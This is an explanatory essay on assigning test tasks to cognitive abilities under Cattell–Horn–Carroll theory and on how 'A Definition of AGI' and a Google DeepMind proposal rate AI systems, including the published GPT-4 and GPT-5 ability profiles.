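# Assigning Test Tasks to Cognitive Abilities and Rating AI Systems on Them

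## Abilities, test tasks and ratings: the terms and the steps

A per-ability rating is a score that an AI system receives on a single human cognitive ability, such as working memory or inductive reasoning, usually by comparison with people. A system's ratings on a list of abilities make up its ability profile. Two recent papers propose using such profiles to judge how near a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the range of cognitive abilities that people have. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) rates AI models on ten abilities and adds the ratings up to a percentage. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, sets out a procedure for finding where a system falls within a sample of people on each of ten abilities, but does not yet rate any real system.

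An ordinary machine learning benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring the answers, and the score covers only those questions. Someone who reports a rating for induction makes the broader claim that the system can or cannot find hidden rules in material it has not yet seen. If true, that claim is much more useful than a benchmark score, but it is also much harder to support.

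People want such ratings partly because they are dissatisfied with single total scores. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that scores 90% overall but nothing on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep new information from recent experience. It would have a kind of amnesia that the total would hide. The real profiles they published were nearly as uneven. GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, got all ten points for mathematics and none for long-term storage. The researchers also worry that developers make up for missing storage by feeding a model huge amounts of text afresh each time, so users who see only the finished product may credit the system with a memory it does not have.

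Burnell and colleagues also want to use profiles for diagnosis. They expect that a system unable to plan will struggle with long, multi-step tasks, and that one with little social understanding will do badly in complicated dealings with people. They admit that researchers still have to demonstrate these links, and they want developers to test a system on the actual work before deploying it, whatever its profile.

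### The theory behind the list of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues take their list from Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges human cognitive abilities in three layers. The theory is based on factor analysis, in which a researcher gives many tests to many people, measures how strongly the scores on each pair of tests correlate, and looks for a smaller number of hidden variables, or factors, that would explain the correlations. For example, if people who do well on number series also tend to do well on matrix puzzles, and the two tests correlate more strongly with each other than either does with vocabulary, the researcher infers a factor that the two share.

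Kyllonen, writing for the OECD, traces the theory from Charles Spearman's 1904 analysis of correlations among school-like tests, through Raymond Cattell and John Horn's distinction between fluid ability (reasoning about new problems) and crystallised ability (acquired knowledge), to the model that John Carroll published in 1993 after reanalysing some 460 datasets. The combined theory has general ability, or *g*, at the top, 17 broad abilities below it, and narrow abilities, which individual tests measure, at the bottom. Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues (2025) count over 80 narrow abilities in *Toward a Consensus Model of Cognitive–Reading Achievement Relations Using Meta-Structural Equation Modeling*. Niileksela, Hajovsky and colleagues (2026), largely the same team, count more than 70 in *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations*, so the number is evidently not quite settled.

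The table lists the ten broad abilities closest to the ten domains that Hendrycks and colleagues use. Most of the tasks resemble tests in the Woodcock–Johnson battery, an American series of tests that an examiner gives to one person at a time.

| Broad ability | One narrow ability within it | A typical task |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning: solving new problems | Induction | Find the piece that completes a pattern of shapes |
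| Comprehension-knowledge: what schooling and culture have taught a person | Lexical knowledge | Explain what a word means |
| Short-term working memory: holding and manipulating information for a moment | Working memory capacity | Hear a mixed list of animals and digits, then name the animal that came before the five |
| Long-term storage: learning new information over minutes, hours or days | Associative memory | Learn which name goes with which unfamiliar picture, and recall the pairs |
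| Retrieval fluency: getting stored information out quickly | Ideational fluency | List as many uses of a pencil as possible |
| Visual processing: thinking with images | Visualization | Pick out a shape after someone has rotated it |
| Auditory processing: telling sounds apart and working with them | Phonetic coding | Hear separate speech sounds and blend them into a word |
| Processing speed: doing simple things fast | Perceptual speed | Find matching letter patterns against the clock |
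| Reading and writing | Reading decoding | Read printed words aloud |
| Quantitative knowledge | Mathematical achievement | Work out a calculation |

Horn and Carroll agreed less than the single name CHC suggests. McGrew (2023), in *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, recalls that the test author Richard Woodcock brokered the label in 1999 for practical reasons, while two test batteries were being developed, and that both Horn and Carroll came to regret how people understood it. They disagreed about the top layer, the general factor. According to Kyllonen, a strong general factor explains 30–70% of the differences between people on any test. Horn thought this factor was a statistical abstraction with no brain mechanism behind it, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological but conceded that it might be a mathematical artefact. McGrew, who is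 also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*, now recommends speaking of CHC theories in the plural. This disagreement matters less for rating abilities one at a time, since the two models are much closer on the broad abilities.

Critics also object that the makers of the Woodcock–Johnson tests used the theory to design their batteries and then used data from those batteries to confirm it. McGrew largely accepts this for the early years but considers it moot today, citing a later analysis of six batteries and more than 3,900 people that supported the CHC classification of 65 of 66 tests.

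That evidence is respectable, but all of it concerns how people differ from one another. We can infer much else from a person's score on a reasoning test because people's scores on different tests are correlated. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this correlation need not hold for AI systems, so they give every broad ability the same weight.

### The measurement terms

An examiner can see a person choose option six but cannot directly observe induction, the ability behind that choice. Induction is a construct, an unobserved thing that the test maker wants to measure. A task whose score counts as evidence about a construct is an indicator task.

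Few tasks draw on only one ability, a problem called task impurity. A construct-irrelevant demand is anything a task requires that is not part of the ability being tested. A printed matrix puzzle, for example, requires eyesight, so a blind person's failure on it is no evidence about their induction, and neither is the failure of an AI model that misreads the image. Repeating the test does not help, because the blind person would fail again for the same reason. Hajovsky and colleagues describe construct-irrelevant variance as *reliable* variance that belongs to another construct.

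Reliability is how far a rating stays the same when the items, the occasion or the graders change. Test makers express it as a coefficient that normally lies between 0 (all noise) and 1 (no noise). *Linguistic Influences on Cognitive Test Performance* reports coefficients of internal consistency, which reflect how well the items within one test agree with each other, for the 18 cognitive tests of the fourth Woodcock–Johnson edition. They range from 0.74 to 0.97, with a median of 0.89. These coefficients are based on people's results, so they don't show how consistent an AI system's results will be. Burnell and colleagues point out that the same system can produce wildly different results when an evaluator repeats the same task, especially if the task has many steps.

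Validity is the degree to which evidence supports an interpretation of a score. It is a property of the interpretation, not of the test. The same matrix score might be good evidence of induction in a schoolchild but no evidence of it in a model whose training data included the answer key. A rating can be highly reliable but have poor validity, as the blind examinee's would.

### From an ability to a rating

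To rate an AI system on an ability, an evaluator has to choose the ability, choose tasks for it, fix the testing conditions, choose a reference group, set a pass mark, grade the answers and report the result. Some evaluators skip a step or don't state what they chose, but they still make the choice implicitly. Induction is a convenient example for all seven steps because it has a classic test and Hendrycks and colleagues explain in detail what they do with it.

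Carroll described induction tasks as ones in which the examinee has to discover the implicit rules that govern the material, then show that they have found them by stating the rules or choosing among alternatives (quoted in *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)*). Hendrycks and colleagues adopt this ability almost unchanged and keep it under fluid reasoning, which they rename on-the-spot reasoning. The choice of ability depends on whose list one uses. Burnell and colleagues do not start from CHC theory, and their ten faculties include attention, social cognition and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), none of which is a separate domain for Hendrycks and colleagues. Speed makes up a tenth of the total in *A Definition of AGI*. Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but they still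 want evaluators to record it.

Hendrycks and colleagues test induction with Raven's Progressive Matrices, a long-established set of puzzles. In puzzles of this type, as Warne describes them in *In the Know*, a box of geometric shapes forms a pattern with the bottom right portion missing, and the examinee chooses which of eight options completes it. For example, in a grid of three rows and three columns, every row might contain a circle, a square and a triangle in some order, with the number of dots inside the shapes going up by one from left to right. If the last row starts with a triangle holding one dot and a circle holding two, the missing piece is a square holding three. The examinee is not told either rule and has to infer both. Hendrycks and colleagues keep two sets of such puzzles private, because a model that had seen the items in training could pick the right options without induction.

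The testing conditions cover how the puzzle is presented to the examinee and what help is allowed. Hendrycks and colleagues present the puzzles both as pictures and as descriptions in words, and give each form half of the credit. The description removes the demand on eyesight, but its writer has already decided that the picture consists of shapes and dots in rows, and noticing that is arguably part of the puzzle. Burnell and colleagues add that, for comparison, people and machine should get the same instructions, any worked examples, response format and access to tools.

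A count of correct answers is hard to interpret without other people's counts for comparison. Suppose a system solves 40 puzzles out of 60. It might outscore 55% of adults of all educational backgrounds but only 40% of university graduates. These numbers are invented, but one would expect a shift of this kind, which here moves the system from above the median to below it with no change in its answers. Niileksela and colleagues explain that publishers of human tests usually compare examinees with a large sample that represents a particular population at a particular time, such as the United States around the date of a census. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, reasoning that real-world tasks call for knowledge that people mostly acquire by adulthood and through schooling. *A Definition of AGI* is less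 definite about the comparison group. Its main standard is a "well-educated adult", but its instructions for the matrix puzzles mention only a percentile within "a human population".

After finding a system's percentile, an evaluator still has to decide which percentiles earn credit. Hendrycks and colleagues give one point from the median up and two from the 90th percentile up. They score the drawn and the described puzzles separately, so induction is worth up to four points out of a hundred. Burnell and colleagues report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms, without setting a pass mark for any single ability. They use the median and the 99th percentile as reference points for interpreting a whole profile.

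Matrix puzzles are easy to grade because only one option is right, which is unusual among the tasks in these schemes. A grader has to use judgment when a system writes a paragraph on the benefits of exercise or speaks a sentence with a sigh in the middle. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and expect that different people may arrive at different totals.

The next step is to report the scores. *A Definition of AGI* gives GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, none of the four points for induction and gives GPT-5 two. A system could earn two points by scoring at the 95th percentile on puzzles described in words and the 30th on drawn ones, or at the 70th on both. The first system has a problem with images and the second has a moderate grasp of induction, but a reader who sees only the two points can't tell them apart. Burnell and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish an estimate of uncertainty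 with each score, but *A Definition of AGI* gives only the scores.

There are four competing views on how to carry out these steps. Hendrycks and colleagues hold that a list of well-described tasks and a human grader are enough, so their approach is distinctive in its task selection and grading. Burnell and colleagues hold that a rating needs a measured sample of people who did the same tasks under the same conditions, which makes the reference group the decisive step. A third group would rate tasks or systems on described levels, and differs from the first two by setting the pass mark with a written description instead of a percentile. A fourth group wants separate evidence of validity for every rating. Their objection comes at the earliest step, when an evaluator picks a task and assumes that it measures the ability in its label.

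## How human test makers decide which ability a task measures

School psychologists had to work out which ability a task measures long before anyone rated AI models. No single battery covers every CHC ability, so a psychologist who wants to assess a child more fully adds subtests (the short tests that make up a battery) from other batteries. This only works if someone has already established what each subtest measures. The best-known procedure for this is cross-battery assessment, which Dawn Flanagan and Kevin McGrew introduced in the late 1990s. They based it on McGrew's 1997 version of CHC theory. *Essentials of Cross-Battery Assessment* (Flanagan, Ortiz and Alfonso, 2013) covers 759 subtests from more than 100 batteries.

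Test makers accept that every subtest has some task impurity, meaning that it also draws on abilities other than the one it is meant to measure, so a label names only what a subtest mainly measures. The label can come from factor analysis, expert consensus or both. Broad labels generally come from factor analysis of people's scores, and narrow labels from a study of what each subtest requires, according to *A comparison of confirmatory factor analysis and task analysis of fluid intelligence cognitive subtests* (Parkin, 2010).

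### Broad abilities and factor loadings

A loading is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that measures how closely people's scores on a subtest follow a factor. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in those scores that the factor accounts for, so a loading of 0.7 means the factor accounts for about half. Loadings also predict correlations between subtests. If two subtests load 0.8 and 0.7 on fluid reasoning and have nothing else in common, their scores should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

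In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher specifies in advance which subtests belong to which factor, calculates the correlations this predicts, and compares them with those in real scores. If a matrix subtest correlates with shape-rotation subtests more strongly than the model predicts, the researcher can let it load on visual processing as well, or move it there entirely, and see whether the predictions improve.

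This is a better check when the same people have taken subtests from several batteries, because within one battery a subtest can only group with the other subtests its publisher included. Caemmerer, Keith and Reynolds (2020) analysed six batteries in *Beyond individual intelligence tests*, which McGrew cites in defence of the CHC labels. They studied broad abilities, though, so their support for the broad labels does not automatically extend to the narrow ones.

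In the early years of the approach, Flanagan and McGrew also graded how cleanly a subtest measured its broad ability. A strong measure had a loading above 0.50 on its main factor, and any loading on another factor was no more than half as large. If the other loading was more than seven-tenths of the main one, they called the subtest mixed. Most subtests between these limits counted as moderate. A subtest with loadings of 0.60 and 0.20 would be strong, one with 0.60 and 0.35 moderate, and one with 0.60 and 0.50 mixed. The cut-offs are conventions, and a slightly different sample could easily move a subtest across one of them.

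A composite score can also mix abilities. The fourth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC) had a Perceptual Reasoning Index that combined two fluid reasoning subtests with Block Design, in which the child arranges coloured blocks to copy a pattern. Block Design mainly measures visual processing, so two children could get the same index score, one through good reasoning and the other through good visual processing.

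### Narrow abilities and expert judgment

Factor analysis helps less with narrow abilities. To separate induction from deduction, a researcher would need several tests of each, all taken by the same people, and few batteries include that many. Experts therefore look at a subtest's content, its format and what the examinee has to do, and match these to the definitions of the narrow abilities.

Flanagan and colleagues ran an expert consensus study on the subtests new to their 2013 edition and used it for both broad and narrow labels. Some broad labels may therefore have started as expert opinion, before anyone had tested them against scores. Consensus is also limited evidence, because experts who learned the same theory from the same books may well agree for that reason alone.

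Concept Formation, a subtest of the third Woodcock–Johnson edition, is fairly easy to classify because factor analysis and expert judgement fit together well. The examinee sees coloured shapes, some inside a box and some outside, and has to say what rule puts a shape in the box. For example, the boxed shapes might all be either red or large. In factor analysis, the subtest groups with tests of fluid reasoning. Experts then consider what the examinee does. Discovering a rule from examples is close to Carroll's definition of induction, so the subtest is labelled fluid reasoning at the broad level and induction at the narrow level.

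Arithmetic, from the WISC, is harder to classify. The child hears a word problem and solves it without pencil or paper. Working memory is a reasonable choice, because the child has to keep the numbers in mind, and the publisher put Arithmetic under working memory in the fourth edition. In the fifth edition the publisher moved it to fluid reasoning, although children were still solving spoken problems in their heads. In the factor model behind that edition, Arithmetic also loads on verbal comprehension and working memory.

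Expert judgment and factor analysis agreed only in part when Parkin compared them on six subtests that are supposed to measure fluid reasoning. In one study, 63 middle school students took all six subtests, and a confirmatory factor analysis of their scores showed which ones belonged together. In the other, 32 school psychologists sorted descriptions of the subtests into groups by similarity, and a cluster analysis found the common pattern in their sorting. Parkin advises caution, and 63 students is a small sample for factor analysis, so some of the mismatch could be noise in the scores. But the setting favoured the experts, because they were working practitioners and all six subtests came from one well-studied broad ability. I expect agreement to be no better for less familiar tasks.

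### Why one subtest is not enough

Concept Formation has a clear label, but a score on it should not be reported as the examinee's fluid reasoning, because it covers induction and leaves out the other kinds of reasoning in that broad ability. Test theorists call this construct underrepresentation, meaning that the test is too narrow for the ability it is said to measure. Flanagan and colleagues therefore require at least two relatively pure but qualitatively different indicators for each broad ability, so two induction subtests would not be enough. Concept Formation could instead be paired with Analysis–Synthesis, a Woodcock–Johnson subtest in which the examinee learns a small set of rules and deduces answers from them.

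For a claim about a narrow ability such as induction, an examiner instead needs two or more *similar* subtests, so that the result does not depend on the quirks of one task. A full account of fluid reasoning, with separate claims about induction and deduction, would therefore take at least four subtests.

The Australian Psychological Society gives the example of a psychologist assessing a child's reading with the fourth edition of the WISC. That edition does not specifically measure auditory processing or long-term storage and retrieval, both key predictors of reading, so the psychologist adds subtests from the third edition of the Woodcock–Johnson that measure them.

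Then the examiner has to combine the scores. Averaging them seems natural but gives the wrong answer. Suppose a child scores 85 on both of two subtests, where the mean is 100 and the standard deviation 15, so each score is one standard deviation below the mean. If the subtests correlate at *r*, the formula for the composite, in standard deviations, is

(z₁ + z₂) / √(2 + 2*r*)

With *r* = 0.5 this gives −2/√3, or about −1.15, a score of 83. The composite is lower than either score because fewer children do badly on both subtests than on one. Earlier editions of the book used rules of thumb for this step, while the 2013 edition uses formulas based on the subtests' typical correlations and reliabilities.

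Composites are also more reliable than single subtests. The median subtest reliability in the fourth edition of the Woodcock–Johnson is 0.89. Two subtests with that reliability and a correlation of 0.5 form a composite with a reliability of about 0.93. This is one reason Flanagan and colleagues interpret clusters of subtests rather than single ones.

Even so, a shared label does not make two scores interchangeable. *Are Cattell-Horn-Carroll broad ability composite scores exchangeable across batteries?* describes a common assumption among school psychologists that a person's composites for the same broad ability should come out about the same, whichever subtests are used. That is a strong assumption. Even if two fluid reasoning composites correlate at 0.7, about three people in ten will get scores at least 12 points apart. A child could look average on one battery and clearly below average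 on the other.

Test makers have not covered the whole theory either. Alfonso, Zinkiewicz and Flanagan (2022), in *CHC Broad & Narrow Abilities Measured*, found that tests from 2014 to 2022 frequently represented 13 of the 17 broad abilities and 48 of the more than 80 narrow ones. For the remaining narrow abilities, an examiner may struggle to find even one ready-made indicator, let alone two.

### The dispute over the labels

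Some psychologists think the labels imply too much. Two prominent critiques are *Challenges to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll Theory* (Canivez and Youngstrom, 2019) and *Deconstructing CHC* (Wasserman, 2019). Two of the objections apply directly to classification.

The factors replicate poorly. Confirmatory factor analysis starts from a model the researcher favours, and several models may fit the same scores nearly as well. Exploratory factor analysis, in which the researcher does not fix in advance which subtests go together, often finds fewer factors than the score report lists. When Canivez and others applied it to the fifth edition of the WISC, the visual and fluid reasoning subtests formed a single factor, where the publisher reports two. If that is right, an expert who labels one of these subtests "fluid reasoning" and not "visual processing" is making a distinction that the children's scores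 do not support.

The other objection is that little reliable variance is left for the ability on the label once the general factor is accounted for. In an invented but realistic subtest of fluid reasoning, the general factor accounts for 50% of the differences between people, fluid reasoning as distinct from the general factor for 10%, something specific to the task for 25%, and random error for 15%. The subtest has a respectable reliability of 0.85, but most of the reliable variance comes from the general factor, and only 10% of the total variance comes from the ability on the label. Any variance due to a narrow ability would be part of the 25%, mixed with whatever is peculiar to that one task.

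Flanagan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers such as Canivez and Marley Watkins consider general ability the most important thing to assess, because it predicts most of what tests can predict about school and work. They reply that broad and narrow abilities still explain a significant part of the differences in particular academic skills, beyond what general ability explains. They add that the general factor is of little use to a psychologist who wants to know a particular child's strengths and weaknesses. McGrew replies that the six-battery analysis supported the broad labels for nearly all the subtests.

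These replies seem fair for broad abilities if each score combines several subtests. They are much weaker for narrow abilities. Both sides could accept that a narrow ability can help predict reading across thousands of children, even though one child's score on one subtest is very weak evidence of that child's ability.

The dispute also affects how to interpret a machine's score on a matrix puzzle. A person's puzzle score is informative largely because people's scores on different tests correlate, a pattern called the positive manifold. Kyllonen notes that psychologists still disagree about whether this pattern comes from a general factor, a shared pool of elementary processes (sometimes called bonds) or a network of abilities. If the critics are right about how much of the score is general, the puzzle is only a modest measure of induction even in people, and an evaluator cannot assume that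 the rest of the score means the same thing in a machine.

### Which safeguards a machine lacks

With human examinees, several safeguards limit the damage that a wrong label can do.

The first is the norm sample, the group of people whose scores define the scale. Even cross-battery assessment is weak here, because no single group has taken all the subtests that an examiner might combine. Flanagan and colleagues tell examiners to use as few batteries as possible, and to choose ones whose publishers tested their samples within a few years of each other. Two good batteries are typically enough to cover seven to nine broad abilities. An evaluator who collects tasks for a machine from unrelated datasets may have no norms. Without them, a score of 70% on one task and 50% on another does not show which ability is stronger.

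Loadings are harder to replace. A loading describes how scores vary together across people, so a single AI system cannot have one. An evaluator could give the same tasks to a hundred models and run a factor analysis on the results, but the factors would describe how those models differ. They might depend mostly on the models' size and training data, and might not include anything like induction. Without loadings, an evaluator also loses the method a researcher could use to discover that Arithmetic was in the wrong place.

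Reliability coefficients do not carry over to machines either, because they compare the differences between examinees with the random error in their scores. On a human test with a reliability of 0.89, the typical error in one person's score is about five points on the usual scale. An evaluator can measure a machine's error directly by running it many times, which is easier than repeatedly testing a child. This shows how much the machine's scores vary, but it does not give a reliability coefficient.

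The remaining method is expert judgment, and experts judge a task by what it demands of a person. In the Woodcock–Johnson subtest Oral Vocabulary, the examinee hears and sees a word and must give another with the same or a similar meaning. Riverside Insights' *Test Descriptions*, the publisher's guide to the fifth edition, labels it lexical knowledge. That label is sensible for most people, who can hear and read the word without trouble, so the item tests only their vocabulary. A system that transcribes speech badly could fail the same item despite knowing the word, and the label doesn't reflect this possibility. A human examiner would probably notice that the examinee had misheard.

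## The view that listed tasks and a human grader are enough

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues published what they describe as a large collection of well-scoped tasks, each with a description and usually a few examples. They borrow heavily from tests such as the Woodcock–Johnson, which has fixed items, a script, and tables that compare a raw score with other people's, but they stress that their collection is neither a dataset nor an automatic evaluation. Anyone with access to an AI system can ask it questions of this kind, decide whether it can do each task, and add up the points. Graders can supplement the examples with the best tests available at the time.

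The list spells out Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". The standard is what educated people can commonly do, not their combined expertise. The list leaves out commercially valuable know-how, so a high score does not directly predict automation. It also leaves out touch and motor skill, because the aim is to measure the mind rather than its sensors and limbs.

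### From a broad ability to a task

Hendrycks and colleagues give each of the ten domains ten points, for a total of 100, and split the domains into 47 narrower abilities with quite uneven weights. Speed has ten parts worth one point each, while long-term memory retrieval has only two parts, with six points for fluency and four for not making things up. They explain why the domains weigh the same but say little about how they divided the points within each one. One exception is visual working memory, which gets four points partly because other domains already test some textual and auditory memory.

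An entry for a narrow ability usually contains a definition, a weight and some example questions. Many entries also specify whether the grader should use text, images or sound, and some name a test and a target score. Most note that the ability is "highly related" to a particular CHC ability. This wording is looser than a psychologist's classification of a subtest, and Hendrycks and colleagues report no factor analysis or expert consensus study to support it. The labels rest on the team's own judgment, though the team includes McGrew.

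The labels in the notes cover 13 of the theory's 17 broad abilities and roughly 46 narrow ones, so the scheme is nominally about as broad as the recent human tests that Alfonso and colleagues surveyed. Some labels fit their tasks much better than others, as the entries for induction, memory span and phonetic coding show.

Induction and its task, Raven's matrices, are the closest match, since both come from human testing. The entry is also the best specified in the scheme and leaves the grader little freedom, because a percentile decides the points. But it is one of the hardest for just anyone to administer. The puzzles are private, so an outside grader would have to find other matrix puzzles and figures for how well people do on them.

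Memory span is the length of the longest list a person can repeat in order after seeing or hearing it once. The scheme uses this label for textual recall, which is worth one of the ten points for working memory. In one example, the system must repeat a short list (dog, 7, apple, 3, chair), which is an ordinary span item. In another, it must pick out the nonsense words in a list and put them in alphabetical order. Sorting words requires more than remembering them, so this item seems closer to working memory capacity, which CHC theory treats as a separate narrow ability. The entry also doesn't set a list length, so the grader has to choose one, whereas a span test for people looks for the length at which they start to fail.

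Phonetic coding, worth one point under auditory processing, is the ability to hear separate speech sounds, blend them into words and take words apart. In one example, the system hears "row" and, two seconds later, "d", and has to give the word they form. In others, it has to say "glint" without the "l" or judge whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme. A psychologist who tests children's reading would recognise all of these tasks. The system also has to repeat a string of nearly 30 letters, digits and symbols with about a second between them. Hardly anyone could do that after hearing the string once, so if the grader reads it aloud, the item tests memory span more than phonetic coding.

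### Where the scheme departs from CHC theory

Some tasks have no counterpart in CHC theory. One is theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want, which gets two points under on-the-spot reasoning. In one example, Mary picks up a can of Pringles that has mouldy chips inside and walks to the cashier, and the system must judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) also lists no direct CHC counterpart for social abilities, including theory-of-mind tasks, in its table matching abilities to CHC domains. Planning, worth one point, is another task added to the theory. A sample problem is to fit a 14-day trip to three European cities around the available direct flights and a meeting with a friend.

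Hendrycks and colleagues also broaden retrieval to include accuracy as well as the speed that CHC theory covers, because language models often make up facts, or hallucinate. For instance, a grader might ask for the key strategy behind Napoleon's victory in his South African campaign. The system should answer that Napoleon never campaigned there.

Image generation is a less clear-cut case because it does have a CHC label, imagery. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the comparison is loose, since people picture simple things in their minds and often need tools to express anything complicated, whereas an AI system computes the image directly. They include the task anyway because they consider turning abstract ideas into new images a critical part of general intelligence today, and they treat the result as a proxy for imagination.

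Tasks worth about 22 of the 100 points have no narrow CHC label. Besides theory of mind, planning and hallucination, they include history, recognising and describing images, and the quality of the system's voice.

Other CHC abilities are merged or left out. General knowledge combines comprehension-knowledge with domain-specific knowledge, and speed combines processing speed with reaction speed and, to a lesser extent, psychomotor speed. Smell, touch, kinesthetic and psychomotor abilities, which *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) lists among the CHC broad abilities, have no domain. Leaving out abilities is common. For example, *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* keeps only five domains for its own ratings.

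One of the labels looks misplaced. In human testing, visualization is the ability used in mental rotation and similar tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues give that label to an image-editing task under visual working memory, in which the system might have to remove a dock and a bird from a photograph. They put their rotation and folding tasks under visual reasoning, with labels for closure speed, flexibility of closure and length estimation. A reader looking for a machine's visualization score in the published profile would probably look in the wrong place.

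None of this counts against CHC theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory, which was not devised to judge AI, from later choices about how to adapt tests, weight them and certify a system, and argues that rating schemes should disclose those choices. Hendrycks and colleagues publish their weights, tasks and labels. Their paper describes CHC theory as the most empirically validated model of human cognition, but a fifth of the points in their scheme fall outside the evidence for the theory. For the rest, the evidence supports the category more than the particular task.

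### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues rated two OpenAI models, with GPT-5 in its "Auto" mode. The last column shows where GPT-5 lost points.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | GPT-5's missing points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Half of induction; adapting to changed rules |
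| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sound; most visual tasks; half of cross-modal tasks |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucination; part of fluency |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning; spatial scanning; part of perception and generation |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Phonetic coding; rhythm; musical judgment; part of voice |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Everything except reading, writing and arithmetic |
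| **Total** | **27** | **57** | |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, and ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) attribute the improvement mainly to image and audio support, better mathematics and a much larger context window (the amount of material a model can take in at once). Their essay helps explain several of the scores, and Khoja is also a co-author of *A Definition of AGI*.

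For example, GPT-5 got no points for visual reasoning, because a system has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks to earn them. On a subset of one of these, a set of spatial reasoning tasks called SPACE, GPT-5 scored 70.8%, while people averaged 88.9%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored only 43.8%, so the zero hides real progress. GPT-5 also got a zero for hallucination, because it made up answers to more than 30% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of highly specific factual questions, and the limit is 5%.

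Khoja and Hiscott also report that models do worse than most people on Raven's matrices when shown the drawings, but that top models score 15 to 40 points higher, and better than most people, when given a description in words. GPT-5 therefore probably earned both of its points for induction on the described puzzles. Khoja and Hiscott conclude that the remaining weakness is more in perception than in reasoning. If they are right, part of the gap in the reasoning row belongs under visual processing.

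Some combinations of scores would be very strange in a person. GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech, including noisy recordings, but none for phonetic coding. It is hard to imagine someone who can transcribe a conversation in a noisy pub as well as other people can but can't hear that "tref" and "gref" rhyme. If a human examinee got these scores, we would suspect a mistake in the testing, but a machine may be able to transcribe speech without the ability that people use for it.

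These results are now more than a year old, and nobody appears to have published a rating of a newer system made with the same scheme. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only the two OpenAI models. Khoja gave no new score in a comment on a later posting of his essay with Hiscott, but he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast of a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Other researchers have reused the framework for different purposes. For example, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the framework's ten domains to two for a mathematical model of how AI use might affect human thinking.

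Newer systems would probably earn at least some of the points GPT-5 missed. GPT-5 did not get the point for adaptation, which depends on a card-sorting test whose sorting rule changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this ability as related to ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive environments in which a system has to work out the goals. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. Astra would therefore be unlikely to score zero on adaptation, although only the card-sorting test, or a good substitute, would show whether it earns the point. AGI Society also notes that nobody has directly evaluated Astra on some of the dimensions researchers have proposed for general intelligence.

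### The case for specifying tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues give two main reasons for not fixing a set of questions. One is contamination. AI companies sometimes train models on data very similar or identical to a test, which raises the score without improving the ability being tested. A grader who is free to write new questions can rephrase an item or ask a similar one and see whether the system still succeeds.

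The other reason is that a dataset covers only part of the task it represents, so a system can do well on the dataset without being able to do the rest of the task. In one problem from GSM8K, a dataset of arithmetic word problems, Janet has 22 green pens and 10 yellow ones and buys six bags of nine blue pens and two bags of six red ones, which makes 98 pens. If the grader changes six bags to seven, the answer is 107, but a model that had memorised the original could still reply 98. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore treat a good score on a dataset as usually necessary but not sufficient for solving the task. The same applies to their own examples, which they do not regard as exhaustive. They also expect the specification to outlast any particular benchmark. If questions leak or become too easy, graders can replace them without changing the definition.

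The argument about contamination is convincing, since private or freshly written questions are an obvious defence against memorisation. But the scheme depends on datasets more than this argument suggests. Khoja and Hiscott report that the team tested the two models with targeted benchmarks in all ten domains. For many abilities, a benchmark score is enough. For example, a system that scores above 95% on GSM8K earns both points for arithmetic, subject to checks for memorisation and robustness. Those checks distinguish this rule from an ordinary benchmark, but Hendrycks and colleagues do not specify how many altered questions a grader should try, or how far accuracy must drop before the system loses its points.

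The freedom to change the questions also makes scores harder to compare. Publishers of human tests keep items fixed partly because their norms apply only to those items. If one grader used easy word problems in 2025 and another used harder ones in 2027, a system could lose a point without getting any worse. Hendrycks and colleagues let readers decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. That may be good enough for a public argument about whether a system has some ability. It is much less useful for tracking small changes from one model to the next, because a difference of two or three points could come entirely from the choice of questions.

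### The limits that Hendrycks and colleagues concede

Hendrycks and colleagues say their picture of intelligence is not exhaustive and that they deliberately excluded kinesthetic ability. Burnell and colleagues count the scheme among existing efforts that fail to cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. The general knowledge tests are selective, and the examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. The culture questions are openly centred on the United States, so a well-educated adult from Jakarta might do worse on them than one from Chicago for reasons unrelated to ability.

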